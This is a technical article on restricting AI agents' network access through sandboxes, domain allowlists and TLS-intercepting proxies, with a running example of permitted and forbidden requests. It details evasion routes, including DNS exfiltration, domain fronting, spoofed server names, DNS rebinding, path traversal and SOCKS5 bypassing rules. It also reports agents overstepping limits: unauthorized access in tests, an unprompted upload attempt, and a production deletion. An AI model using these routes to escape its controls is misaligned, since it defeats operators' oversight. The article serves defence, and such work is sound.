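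OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, instead removes every network route except the one to the proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the agent has its own network namespace, and the proxy listens at the host's end of the virtual cable that connects the namespace to the host. A program that ignores the proxy settings therefore can't connect to anything else.

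On Linux, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can run its sandbox in an empty network namespace, where processes cannot reach a proxy on the host over the network. The documentation of *koda-sandbox*, a tool that borrowed its solution from Codex, describes using a Unix domain socket instead. This is a connection point that appears as a file, and because files are not part of the network namespace, the sandbox can still reach it. One helper program inside the sandbox passes the agent's traffic to the socket, and another outside passes it on to the proxy.

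To keep the file from becoming a way to reach other programs on the host, OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* adds a seccomp filter that stops the agent's commands from creating their own Unix domain sockets once the bridge is running. Seccomp works well here because the kind of socket is a plain number in the system call. Until OpenAI changed the code in April 2026, another process of the same user could potentially have inspected or altered the helpers' memory. OpenAI fixed this partly by blocking two system calls that read and write the memory of other processes.

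GitHub rejected using a network namespace with no outside connection, reasoning that each child process of a tool server would need its own setup. This is only partly convincing, since child processes inherit the namespace. The objection does apply when an agent asks Docker to start a container, because Docker's background service creates it outside the agent's namespace. GitHub's host rules force those containers onto the same filtered network.

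Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and hosting agents, attaches the egress policy to the agent's definition. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, contrasts this with a check inside one piece of the agent's code, which misses calls that a helper library makes on its own. The feature is still a preview that Microsoft does not intend for production. Imam also warns that a default of "deny" does not block every connection, because the feature still permits those that the platform requires.

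### Configurations that fail silently

People notice when a firewall blocks too much because their programs stop working, but they have no reason to look for traffic it wrongly allows, since the agent still works normally.

InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* reports tests of several setups on Ubuntu Linux with a stand-in for the agent. In one, an ordinary user set up units in systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux machines, to block network access, but they let all traffic through. In another, a firewall rule meant to block only the agent's user was written as "everyone but the agent, accept", and it refused the last packets of every other user's connections.

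In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The outside organization that ran the test environment had left internet access open by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had none. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By default, the company's security tests now permit no outside connection except to the model's API, and testers must verify this before every evaluation.

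Some products have modes that look like enforcement in a settings file but only log violations. OpenShell blocks connections to servers not on its list, but its rules about individual requests start in "audit" mode, which logs violations and still forwards the requests. Imam's sample policy for Foundry also starts in audit mode, but the next line sets the default action to "Deny", so someone who read only that line would think the policy was already being enforced.

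Codex has two easily confused settings. One gives commands network access, and the other routes that access through the proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that commands have unrestricted direct access if only the first is on. Turning on only the second leaves the network off.

Imam recommends testing one call that should succeed and one that should fail. If the forbidden call is made with curl, it will fail even when the only protection is an environment variable, because curl uses the proxy set in that variable. A useful test therefore also includes a program that ignores the proxy settings, and covers IPv6, name lookups, unusual ports and the host's own address.

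### Name lookups and other protocols

A name lookup can carry data out even if the agent never connects to the server it looks up. GitHub lets agents send lookups only to approved name servers, by default Google's, and presents this as protection against servers that an attacker controls. This stops the agent from contacting such a server directly, but data can still reach it through Google's server, which queries the domain's own name server about any name it has not cached. If the attacker owns else.example, a lookup for a name ending in else.example can carry stolen data to the attacker's server in the first part of the name.

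simedw avoids this by removing lookups from the sandbox altogether. That is harder with forced redirection, because a program that doesn't know about the proxy usually looks up an address before it connects. Vercel keeps lookups but applies its list of permitted domains to them.

None of the seven sample requests can be sent as a name lookup, but a lookup could carry the API token for the cloud host. Whoever receives the token could then delete the production volume from another machine.

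An agent may need protocols other than those used for web traffic, such as SSH to manage a server, a database's own protocol, or SMTP to send mail. simedw's proxy handles only web traffic, and GitHub's firewall drops SSH and other protocols regardless of destination. Blocking these protocols stops traffic from bypassing the proxy, but it also prevents some legitimate work. If an operator opened a direct route for SMTP, the agent could email an outsider without going through the web proxy.

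OpenShell can relay other protocols after checking the server, the port and the program that made the connection. Codex's proxy supports SOCKS5, a general protocol for passing connections through a proxy. The traffic still goes through one point, but the proxy has less information for deciding whether to allow it.

### The model provider and tools that run elsewhere

Almost every agent has to reach a language model, usually one running on another company's servers. Some designs put the whole agent program in the sandbox and send its calls to the model through the proxy. OpenShell does this with the address inference.local, which NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces default-deny networking* (2026) describes as the only built-in exception to the system's default of blocking everything.

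On a developer's machine, by contrast, Codex applies its network rules only to the commands that the agent runs and to any programs those commands start. The Codex program itself is outside those rules because it has to contact the model, so by Anderson's reasoning it is part of the security apparatus.

With either arrangement, whatever the agent includes in its messages to the model leaves the machine. simedw points out that allowing network access to a provider's API allows every operation the API offers. For some providers, these operations include tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search or a connector to a customer's mail account.

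Suppose the agent sends the email to an outsider through such a connector. The provider's server, not the agent's machine, connects to api.mail.example. The local proxy handles only a conversation with the model provider, so it never receives the request that sends the email, even if all of the machine's traffic passes through it.

Codex, for example, has separate controls for web search and for commands' network access. By default, search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, and it stays on when commands are blocked from the network. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's internal settings for both. One setting limits search to the index. The others turn on the proxy, list the permitted and forbidden domains, and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

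Foundry has several exits as well. According to Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking*, an agent that a customer builds and deploys runs in a small virtual machine, and its own traffic leaves through that machine's network interface. Its calls to tool servers go through a separate proxy that Microsoft manages. Agents that a customer defines only by configuration have no such virtual machine on their path, so a firewall at that interface would miss their requests. Microsoft also offers switches that let traffic to some hosts, such as GitHub and the Python package index, bypass the customer's firewall and leave through the platform's exit. These switches are useful when a firewall works only with addresses and the hosts' addresses keep changing.

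An agent without direct internet access might still reach the internet by writing a script that a program outside the sandbox runs later. Git, the version control system, can run scripts from a project's .git directory, which Codex makes read-only by default even where the agent may edit the rest of the project. The same problem arises when a build server with network access runs code that the agent has changed. An operator who claims complete mediation of external effects has to account for these programs and the provider's servers as well as the agent's own packets.

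### Running with no network

The strongest option is to give the agent's programs no network at all. A network namespace without a cable or a bridge has no route out, so there is no proxy to configure or trust. None of the seven sample requests can leave, whatever code the agent writes and however it encrypts or pads its traffic. This also protects against behaviour nobody expected. InsiderLLM recounts a test by the AI company Cohere in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba, made an unprompted attempt to upload a short piece of text to a storage service. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route out. Cohere saw such attempts in fewer than one in 100,000 calls and did not know whether they were deliberate or left over from training.

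The guarantee holds only if the isolation works, the provider's remote tools are off, and nobody runs the agent's output outside the isolated environment without checking it. The agent can still use a model, because the program that calls the model can stay outside while the commands run inside. Codex works this way by default on a developer's machine.

The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. The setup phase has network access and installs the packages the project needs. The system then removes any secrets that setup used, and the agent starts, offline by default. Without network access, the agent can still edit code, run tests that need no outside service, and analyse data that is already there.

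Full disconnection doesn't suit an agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs another package. Tuttle also lists cloning a repository, querying a database and uploading a result among the jobs it makes impractical. For the company in the running example, cutting the network prevents the production deletion, the email to an outsider and the $2,000 payment, but it also stops the agent from listing volumes, deleting the staging volume, writing to a colleague or paying a $20 bill.

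## Domain allowlists: what permission to reach a server permits

Most agents that need the network need only a few servers. A domain allowlist names the servers an agent may contact, and the egress proxy blocks all others. According to *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from the security company PromptArmor, every major vendor offers an allowlist in some form, and allowlists are the primary defence against attackers who trick an agent into sending them private data.

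### The rule and its guarantee

Let L be the list. For each connection c that the agent tries to open, the proxy works out a server name, name(c), and applies one rule:

allow(c) if and only if name(c) matches an entry in L

If every connection passes this check, and name(c) correctly identifies the server that receives the data, then no data goes directly from the agent to an unlisted server. Forcing the agent's connections through the proxy can meet the first condition, but the second depends on how the proxy determines the name.

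The word "directly" matters because a listed server can pass data on, as a mail service does whenever it delivers a message. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the agent does at a listed server. For the sample requests, the effect of each possible entry is:

| Entry in the list | Requests it permits |
|---|---|
| api.cloud.example | List volumes, delete the staging volume, delete the production volume |
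| api.mail.example | Email a colleague, email an outsider |
| api.pay.example | Pay $20, pay $2,000 |

There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to divide seven requests into allowed and blocked, but an allowlist can produce only 2³ = 8 of them, because it allows or blocks each of the three services as a whole. The company's policy is not one of the eight. It permits at least one request to every service, so all three names have to be on the list, and the list then allows all seven requests, including those the policy forbids.

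The grouping depends on how a service names its servers. If the cloud host used separate names for staging and production, the list could permit one deletion and block the other. Amazon's S3 storage, for example, can give each customer's storage area, called a bucket, its own host name. GitHub instead puts the owner and the repository in the path, which TLS encrypts, so a list of host names cannot separate a company's own repositories from a stranger's.

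### How a proxy learns the name

A network packet's header carries an IP address but no host name. According to Barking Iguana's *How to Allowlist Egress by Hostname*, the name appears only in the DNS lookup and the TLS ClientHello. A client configured to use a proxy also sends the name when it asks the proxy to connect. In each case, the name can differ from that of the server that answers.

A packet-filtering firewall can resolve the listed names to IP addresses in advance. Google's cloud firewall does this periodically and stores up to 32 IPv4 and 32 IPv6 addresses for each name, according to Google Cloud's *FQDN objects overview*. This can block legitimate traffic, because large services have more addresses than that and their names resolve to different addresses in different places. Google advises against using the feature for most of its own names, including googleapis.com.

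Filtering by address can also permit too much, because many sites share an address. The documentation of *fqdn policy*, a tool that applies such rules to groups of containers, says that when several hosts share an address, it "allows all of them as soon as one host is allowed". An address can also pass to a new owner while the firewall still has the old entry. For this reason, OpenAI describes its example firewall for development containers as only a starting point and tells users who depend on it to add their own way of refreshing addresses.

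**Name lookups.** The operator can run a name server that answers only for listed names. But an agent that already knows an address doesn't need a lookup, and Barking Iguana adds that a program can send its lookups to another name server inside encrypted web traffic. The operator therefore also needs a separate check on connections. According to Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*, the domain rules in Google's container service restrict connections but allow lookups for every name, so an agent could still use lookups to send data out.

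A program that uses a web proxy first sends it a short plain-text message such as "CONNECT api.cloud.example:443". The proxy checks the name against the allowlist, looks up the address itself, and opens the connection. It then passes encrypted bytes in both directions without reading them. The agent cannot substitute another address because the proxy chooses it, but the proxy cannot determine which site on that server the agent will use.

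With forced redirection, the program isn't configured to use the proxy and sends no CONNECT message. The proxy can instead read the server name in the client's hello, the first message of the TLS handshake, as Vercel's firewall does. But the client writes this name, and AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall* explains that the firewall compares the name with the list but by default doesn't check it against the destination address. An agent could therefore put a listed name in its hello while connecting to an unlisted server. An ordinary client would disconnect if the server didn't present a valid certificate for that name, but an agent that writes its own client can skip this check.

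Amazon now offers an option that also requires the destination address to match one returned by a lookup of the listed domain. A proxy can get a similar result by ignoring the address the agent chose and doing its own lookup of the domain name.

A firewall that only watches traffic also lets the agent connect to the server before there is a name to check, because the client sends the name in its hello message, after the connection opens. AWS warns that attackers might exploit this gap, and has added a feature that delays the connection to the server until the firewall has checked the name.

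Even when the name and the address match, the request may be for another site. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, which select the site by the name in the HTTP request after decrypting it. In domain fronting, that name differs from the one the proxy saw, and a proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic cannot compare the two. The technique works only if the hosting network accepts the mismatch. Docker's *Network policies*, which documents its sandboxes for agents, warns that domain fronting may bypass a domain filter.

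### DNS rebinding

A domain's owner decides which address a lookup returns and can change it at any time. DNS rebinding exploits this to reach machines that the operator meant to block.

Suppose an attacker owns else.example, and a broad allowlist entry permits it. The proxy looks up the name, gets a public address and approves the connection. When the proxy's networking code looks up the name again to open the connection, the attacker's name server returns 10.0.0.5, an address inside the company's network. The agent can now reach an internal machine through the proxy.

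Codex's proxy blocks private addresses by default, even when the hostname is on the allowlist, and it refuses a connection if the DNS lookup fails or times out. OpenAI says these checks reduce the risk of rebinding but do not eliminate it. To eliminate it, the proxy would have to pin the address, connecting only to the one that passed the check. OpenAI advises anyone who expects hostile name servers to add controls at a lower layer. A packet firewall that blocks private addresses would do this, since it acts on the final destination however the proxy resolved it.

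Docker's default policy also blocks private addresses, but the proxy skips the address check for explicitly listed hosts to save time. If the owner of a listed hostname pointed it at a private address, the proxy would allow the connection even without DNS rebinding.

### Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a newer extension to TLS, hides the server name in the handshake. *RFC 9849*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, standardized it in March 2026. The client sends two hellos, one inside the other. The outer one is readable and contains a public name, usually that of the hosting network. The inner one contains the real name, encrypted with a key that the client normally gets through a name lookup.

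In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues measured how widely servers and browsers use ECH. On February 19, 2025, 1.1 million of the 13.4 million domains they monitored (8.2%) supported it, and the hosting network Cloudflare accounted for 99.99% of those. In a scan that July, ECH was available at 15.6% of the responsive domains on a list of the million most popular. Between April and September 2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection on a typical day. Firefox made roughly 180 million ECH connections a day, compared with more than 60 billion in which it included only a dummy version of the extension.

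Those figures describe browsers, and agents mostly use other software. OpenSSL did not support ECH when Hajda and colleagues surveyed the main libraries early in 2026. OpenSSL (2026) announced support in March, after developers had tested it with curl, and OpenSSL 4.0, released on April 14, includes it. More of an agent's ordinary tools will therefore be able to hide the server name, provided that the tools adopt ECH and the servers support it. API servers lag behind; among domains that otherwise supported ECH, "api" was the third most common subdomain to lack it, after "www" and "cdn". Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, expects deployment to take more than the usual cycle of upgrading servers and clients.

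A proxy that reads handshakes finds the name cloudflare-ech.com in an ECH connection to any site on Cloudflare. If that name is not on the allowlist, the proxy blocks the connection, even when the hidden name is permitted. If the operator adds it, the agent can reach more than a million domains. Blocking every hello that contains the ECH extension would cause widespread failures, because browsers put a dummy version in ordinary connections to deter such blocking.

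The public name can also be misleading. Hajda and colleagues found eight configurations on Amazon servers in Tokyo and three at the hosting company Hetzner in Helsinki that used google.com as their public name. A firewall that relied on the outer hello would record connections made with these configurations as connections to Google.

A proxy that handles CONNECT requests is less exposed because it still chooses the address, but it can no longer check that the handshake names the same site. An operator can keep ordinary clients from using ECH by withholding the keys. A sandbox without name lookups withholds them automatically, though the agent might get a key some other way.

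### Which servers an entry covers

Products disagree about what the entry example.com means:

| Product | Does example.com cover api.example.com? | How to include subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's machine | No | \*.example.com, or \*\*.example.com to include example.com itself |
| Docker's sandboxes | No | \*.example.com, plus a separate entry for example.com |
| Amazon's network firewall | No | .example.com, which includes example.com itself |
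| Kiro, custom lists | No | .example.com, which includes example.com itself |
| GitHub's agent firewalls | Yes | Automatic |

Two GitHub pages, *Customize the firewall* and *Network Permissions*, state that an allowlist entry for a domain includes all its subdomains.

Products also resolve conflicts between rules differently. In Codex, a rule that denies a name always overrides one that allows it. In Docker, the most specific rule wins, so an operator can block example.com and all its subdomains but still allow api.example.com. Docker also reverses the usual names for its modes. Its "allowlist mode", the default for new sandboxes, permits everything except the destinations the user blocks, while its "denylist mode" blocks everything except those the user allows. Tuttle mentions other ways untrusted code might get out, including an empty list that lets everything through and a host name that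 the policy engine and the proxy interpret differently.

### Codex's "common dependencies"

Users of the cloud version of Codex can turn on internet access for the agent and choose a preset list of allowed domains. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the 71 domains in the "common dependencies" preset, which programmers often need for downloading and building software. The Chinese edition, *智能体互联网访问*, had the same domains in September 2026. Many belong to specialized package services, such as crates.io for the Rust language, but the list also includes github.com, google.com and azure.com.

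How much these names permit depends on whether they cover subdomains, which OpenAI's page does not specify. The best evidence that they do is Embrace The Red's 2025 post *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, which shows Codex, with the preset on, connecting to a machine that the blog's author had rented and given a name under azure.com. The author reported this to OpenAI, which closed the report the same day as "Not Applicable".

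The list itself is further evidence that subdomains match. It includes pythonhosted.org, but Python packages come from files.pythonhosted.org, so with exact matching this entry would not let Codex download them. However, the list also has separate entries for microsoft.com and packages.microsoft.com, and the second would be redundant if subdomains matched. In *Codex additional allowed domains doesn't work*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says that only exact matches count, to explain why Codex could not fetch Google's fonts. But the user with the problem had already listed the exact names of both font servers, so exact matching doesn't explain the failure. Subdomains very probably match in the cloud version, even though they do not in Codex on a developer's machine.

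On that reading, the three broad names cover a great deal:

- **github.com** includes api.github.com, through which a program can create and delete repositories, open issues and publish files, if it has a token with the right permissions.
- **google.com** includes docs.google.com, where anyone can create a form. PromptArmor points out that a form can accept answers through a specially prepared link, so an agent can deliver data just by fetching the link. A rule that permits only requests for reading would not stop this.
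- **azure.com** includes management.azure.com, where programs create and delete resources in Microsoft's cloud, including disks. It also includes machines that any customer can rent and name.

An agent limited to this list could therefore delete a production disk in Microsoft's cloud if it had a suitable token. The rented machines are a different problem because nobody at the company chose to trust them, yet they count as listed servers under the rule, so the guarantee still holds.

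Other presets have similar entries. Kiro's has all 71 names plus amazonaws.com and aws.amazon.com. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* describes a list that is on by default in new cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most entries are exact host names, but the list also contains \*.googleapis.com, \*.amazonaws.com and \*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com. The Amazon entry covers storage buckets that any customer can create, as well as the API that deletes cloud disks. Anthropic handles GitHub separately, through a proxy that allows API requests only for the repositories attached to the session, a restriction that a domain name alone can't express.

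### Known and unknown destinations

Checking an allowlist takes little compute and gives the same result every time, because the proxy only compares the requested domain with the domains on the list. It does this without using a model or decrypting anything. The check also works whether the agent is careless, mistaken or under an attacker's influence.

OpenAI's documentation gives an example of an attack that an allowlist can stop. A user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue that contains a command to send the latest code change to httpbin.org, a public testing service. If Codex runs the command with unrestricted access, the code reaches httpbin.org. With the "common dependencies" preset, the proxy blocks the request because httpbin.org is not on the list. Allowlists can also prevent accidents. None of the preset's 71 domains belongs to Railway, so a proxy with this preset would have blocked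 the PocketOS deletion regardless of which token the agent had found. But if the agent had needed Railway's API for its work in staging, the operator would have added it to the list, and the deletion would have gone through.

Attackers can read a public preset, and many of the services on it accept content from anyone. PromptArmor gives the example of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where an attacker could get an agent to publish stolen data as a package. The agent doesn't need its own account, because the attacker's instructions can include a key to the attacker's account. Removing the company's credentials from the agent's environment therefore protects the company's accounts but doesn't prevent this kind of theft. When OpenAI introduced the preset, Willison (*Codex agent internet access*, 2025) called the general approach sensible but warned that any of the 71 domains might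 offer a way to send data out.

Docker's documentation for its filter also warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com "permits access to any content on that domain, including user-generated content", and agents could use this access to leak data. Yet the same page includes github.com in its example of a strict policy "for package managers only". Many projects fetch code from GitHub during installation, so its inclusion is understandable, but it shows how hard it is to write a useful list containing only services that strangers cannot use.

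Operators can reduce the problem while still using allowlists. PromptArmor recommends listing a particular cloud customer's exact host instead of the provider's whole domain. A company can also run its own copy of a package registry, so that the agent can download packages without reaching the public registry, where anyone can publish. Tuttle suggests changing the list as the work proceeds, for example by allowing package downloads during setup and blocking them before the agent's own code runs.

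These measures make it much harder to leak data to strangers, but they do less to prevent harmful requests to services that the agent needs. An operator could add api.cloud.example to the allowlist for only the two minutes in which the agent cleans up staging, and the agent could still delete the production volume in that time.

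## TLS interception: reading the request before it leaves

A domain allowlist cannot distinguish between the two volume deletions, because the proxy never reads the requests. With TLS interception, the proxy decrypts the agent's traffic, applies its rules to the readable request, and re-encrypts it for the real server. Many companies already do this with employees' web traffic to look for malware and leaked documents.

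### One connection becomes two

A TLS client accepts a server only if the server presents a certificate for the right name, issued by a certificate authority the client trusts, and proves that it holds the matching private key. To intercept traffic, the operator creates a new certificate authority, which is little more than a pair of keys. The proxy keeps the private key, and the operator adds a certificate containing the public key to the list of trusted authorities in the agent's environment.

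When the agent uses curl to delete the production volume, the following happens:

1. curl sends the proxy a CONNECT message for api.cloud.example, and the proxy approves the name.
2. curl starts a TLS handshake. The proxy makes a certificate for api.cloud.example, signs it with the local authority's private key, and answers in the cloud host's place.
3. curl finds the local authority on its trusted list and completes the handshake. This creates the first TLS session, between curl and the proxy.
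4. curl encrypts the request and sends it. The proxy has the keys to this session, so it can read the method, path, headers (including the token) and body.
5. The proxy applies its rules. If they forbid the request, it returns an error and the cloud host never receives the request.
6. If the rules allow the request, the proxy sends it to the cloud host through a second TLS session, after checking the host's real certificate. The reply comes back through both sessions.

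*Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes much the same sequence for Codex's proxy. "MITM" stands for "man in the middle", an attack that works this way.

The list of trusted certificate authorities causes most of the practical trouble, because programs on the same machine may use different lists. Vaughan notes that most programming languages' standard tools respect the SSL_CERT_FILE environment variable, but Java programs and Electron desktop apps need separate settings. Codex can also have this problem on a company network that intercepts traffic, as Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (2026). The user logs in through the browser, which trusts the company's authority, but Codex's own request for a login token then fails with a certificate error.

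### What the proxy can guarantee

If every connection must pass through the proxy, and the proxy decrypts them all and can parse the requests, it can read each request as it goes to the server. Unlike a probe on a TLS library, the proxy sends the request itself, so the request it checks is the one that goes out.

TLS interception doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, because the agent has no network route except through the proxy. An agent that writes its own client and rejects the proxy's certificate can't connect. If its client ignores certificates altogether, the proxy reads the request as usual. The operator installs the local certificate authority so that ordinary programs keep working.

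Interception also closes some of the gaps in domain allowlists. The proxy can compare the server name in the HTTP request with the one it approved, which exposes domain fronting. Encrypted Client Hello no longer hides the name either. The proxy doesn't have the key to the inner hello, so a client that follows the standard will try again without the extension. The proxy can also read the reply and record whether the cloud host deleted the volume or refused, but only after the event.

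The condition about parsing is stricter than it looks, because the proxy and the server have to interpret the request in the same way. Suppose a rule allows deletions of any path that begins with /v1/volumes/vol-7c1e, the staging volume. The agent sends this:

```
DELETE /v1/volumes/vol-7c1e/../vol-93ab
```

A proxy that checks only the raw text of a path will allow a request if the path begins with a permitted prefix. If the server treats ".." as "go up one level", as file systems do, that request can delete a production volume outside the prefix. In a related attack, request smuggling, the sender makes it ambiguous where one request ends and the next begins, so the proxy reads one request and the server reads two. A well-designed proxy rejects ambiguous input, resolves any ".." in the path before checking it, and forwards a new request built from the parts it checked.

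Even a correctly parsed request may not reveal its effect, which depends on what the server does with it.

### Codex's read-only mode

Codex's network proxy has a "limited" mode, intended for read-only access, that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. HEAD retrieves the headers of a reply without its content, and OPTIONS retrieves the list of methods a server accepts. The mode took about a month to work properly with encrypted traffic.

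OpenAI added the proxy to Codex's public code on January 23, 2026. The documentation for that version, *codex-network-proxy* (2026), warned that the read-only limit applied only to unencrypted HTTP. The proxy passed HTTPS traffic along unread, so an agent in read-only mode could still have deleted a volume that way. This probably affected few people, if any, because OpenAI had not yet connected the proxy to the rest of Codex.

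Four days later, OpenAI changed limited mode to block all HTTPS tunnels. This was safe, but it made the mode useless for almost every remote API. On February 24, OpenAI added interception, which was off by default. According to *codex-network-proxy* (2026), the proxy in limited mode then intercepted HTTPS connections if the user had turned interception on, and otherwise blocked them.

OpenAI dropped the separate switch after one of its engineers objected, during a review in May, that users could turn interception off even when their other settings needed it. In the version that OpenAI merged on May 21, described in *Use named MITM permissions config* (evawong-oai, 2026), interception turns on automatically whenever the mode is limited or the user has written rules for individual requests.

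SOCKS5, the more general proxy protocol that Codex also supports, stays off in limited mode. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that this is because the proxy can't inspect the traffic inside SOCKS5 tunnels, so it can't determine whether an operation only reads data.

Of the seven sample requests, limited mode allows the agent to list volumes and blocks the other six. It would also have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which was a POST request. But harmless queries to Railway's API commonly use POST too, so the agent might not be able to read anything from the API.

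### Rules for individual requests

In May, OpenAI added more precise rules, called hooks. A hook names a host and can specify methods, a path prefix, query parameters and headers. The proxy tries a host's hooks in order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it blocks the request, even in "full" mode, which otherwise permits every method. A hook can also remove or replace headers, so the proxy can add credentials that the agent never has.

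For the cloud host, one hook could permit GET requests for /v1/volumes and another could permit DELETE requests for /v1/volumes/vol-7c1e. The production deletion matches neither, so the proxy blocks it.

The hooks can't check the body of a request. *codex-network-proxy* reserves a field for it "for a future release", and Vaughan reports that Codex rejects any configuration that uses the field. The two emails have the same method, path and headers, so a hook must treat them alike. The two payments differ in one header, Content-Length, which gives the size of the body, but the agent can easily change the size by adding spaces.

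| Request | Read-only mode | Rules on method and path | Rules that also read the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| List volumes | Allows | Can allow | Can allow |
| Delete the staging volume | Blocks | Can allow | Can allow |
| Delete the production volume | Blocks | Can block | Can block |
| Email a colleague | Blocks | Same decision for both emails | Can allow |
| Email an outsider | Blocks | Same decision for both emails | Can block |
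| Pay $20 | Blocks | Same decision for both payments | Can allow |
| Pay $2,000 | Blocks | Same decision for both payments | Can block |

Rules on method and path sort the seven requests into five groups, so they can produce 2⁵ = 32 of the 128 possible policies, compared with eight for an allowlist. They still can't produce the company's policy, which separates the emails by recipient and the payments by amount. A hook would not have helped PocketOS much either. Railway's API takes the operation's name in the body, so a hook that let the agent change anything through the API would also have let it delete the volume.

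A proxy that intercepts TLS can also read the request body. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* describes a small program, written by the operator, that runs outside a sandbox and handles the sandbox's HTTP requests. One example rejects every method except GET, and another passes the body to a function the operator chooses. Such a program could look up an email's recipient or compare a payment amount with a limit.

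OpenAI's user documentation has little about the hooks. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* omits them from its table of settings, and OpenAI's sample configuration from September lists the limited and full modes but no hooks. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which runs to November 18, lists no change to interception in versions 0.166 to 0.170, so the hooks probably still can't match on the request body.

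Vaughan's example of read-only access to an internal service uses an empty action block, which the merged version rejects. Codex reports this error before the proxy starts. A less obvious problem is that, according to Vaughan, hooks don't apply to SOCKS5 traffic, and SOCKS5 is on by default in full mode. Unless the proxy refuses SOCKS5 connections to hosts that have hooks, an agent could use one to bypass the hooks. An operator who relies on hooks should turn SOCKS5 off.

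### Connections that resist interception

Some connections fail when a proxy intercepts them, and others carry data that the proxy can decrypt but not parse. In both cases the operator must either block the traffic, which breaks whatever depends on it, or let it through unread, which gives up the guarantee that every request is read before it leaves.

Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they contain a copy of the certificate or key they expect from their server and reject any other, even one from a trusted authority. These programs stop working if the operator intercepts their traffic. The operator can exempt the server from interception, for example with the ignore_hosts setting in mitmproxy, a widely used interception proxy. But the exemption normally applies to the server, not to the pinned program, so any code the agent writes can use it too. For that server, the operator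 is back to a domain allowlist. Sometimes the operator can turn pinning off in the program instead, which is the best solution where it works.

**Client certificates.** Some servers also require the client to prove its identity with a certificate. The client does this by signing a record of the handshake with its private key. Interception creates two handshakes with different records, so the proxy can't reuse the client's signature from the first in the second. The operator can block the server, exempt it from interception, or give the client's certificate and key to the proxy, which then authenticates to the server as the client. The last option lets the proxy read the traffic and removes the key from the agent's environment.

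**Data encrypted before TLS.** If an agent encrypts a file before sending it in an ordinary request, the proxy can remove the TLS layer but still can't read the file. The rest of the request is harder to hide, because the server must be able to read it. The cloud host would reject an encrypted path, and the mail service needs a readable address to deliver a message. An agent therefore can't hide the production deletion from the proxy, but it can hide what it sends to someone who has the key.

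For API requests in a fixed format, the proxy can block any body that does not fit. The payment service takes a payee and an amount, so a rule can reject everything else. Email is harder to check because blocking encrypted attachments also stops legitimate ones, and an agent can disguise ciphertext as ordinary text or as the pixels of a picture. If the proxy passes the message, it has checked the recipient but not the content. An agent can also hide an operation completely by sending encrypted instructions and the cloud host's token to an outside server, which then makes the request itself. The proxy can prevent this only by blocking that server or keeping the token away from the agent.

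**Protocols the proxy cannot parse.** A tunnel to port 443 can carry SSH or a database's protocol instead of HTTP. WebSockets are a common borderline case because the connection starts as an HTTP request, then switches to messages in whatever format the application uses. A proxy can read the first request but needs extra code to read the messages. The safe default is to block whatever the proxy doesn't recognize, then add a parser for each protocol the agent needs. Blocking HTTP/3 causes little disruption, because most clients fall back to an older version of HTTP.

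### Signed requests

A proxy can read signed requests but can't change them. When a client signs a request to Amazon's cloud services, it combines the method, path, query, some of the headers and usually a hash of the body into one text. It then computes a signature from this text with a secret key and sends it with the request. Amazon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and refuses the request if the result differs.

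A proxy can allow or block a signed request based on anything in it. But if the proxy reduces an amount, corrects a path or replaces a signed header, the server will reject the request unless the proxy has the secret key and signs the new version. A proxy that only replaces the Authorization header, as Codex's hooks can do, works for services that accept a plain token but not for Amazon's.

### Secrets, keys and weaker connections

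An intercepting proxy can read everything the agent sends and receives over the connections it decrypts, including API tokens, the text of emails and payment details. If the agent's calls to its model also go through it, the proxy can read the code and documents in those calls too. A bug in the proxy or a careless log can expose all of this. Codex's proxy logs its decisions with the host and method but, according to *codex-network-proxy*, deliberately leaves out full addresses, paths and queries. This protects secrets, but it also means the log would not show which volume an agent had tried to delete.

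The local authority's private key is also a target, because anyone who obtains it can make certificates for any website, and every program that trusts the authority will accept them. In February 2015, it became public that Lenovo had sold laptops with Superfish, an advertising program that intercepted web traffic and used the same private key on every machine. Researchers extracted the key from one copy. With it, an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network could impersonate a bank to any affected laptop.

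The damage a stolen key can do depends on which programs trust the certificate authority. If only programs in the agent's sandbox trust it, a thief can deceive only those programs. If the operator has added it to the trusted list for the whole computer, the user's browser is at risk too. Codex creates its own authority on each machine and keeps the private key in a folder under its home directory. An operator can use Codex's file rules to stop the agent's commands from reading that folder.

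Interception can also weaken the connection to the real server. The agent's client can check only the proxy's certificate, so it relies on the proxy to check the server's certificate and choose strong encryption. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how well proxies and antivirus programs did this. To detect interception, it compared the browser named in the HTTP request header with the TLS handshake, which each browser starts in a characteristic way. If the header names Firefox but the handshake does not look like Firefox's, something between the browser and the server has probably intercepted the connection.

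Durumeric and colleagues applied this test to nearly eight billion handshakes at three places:

| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
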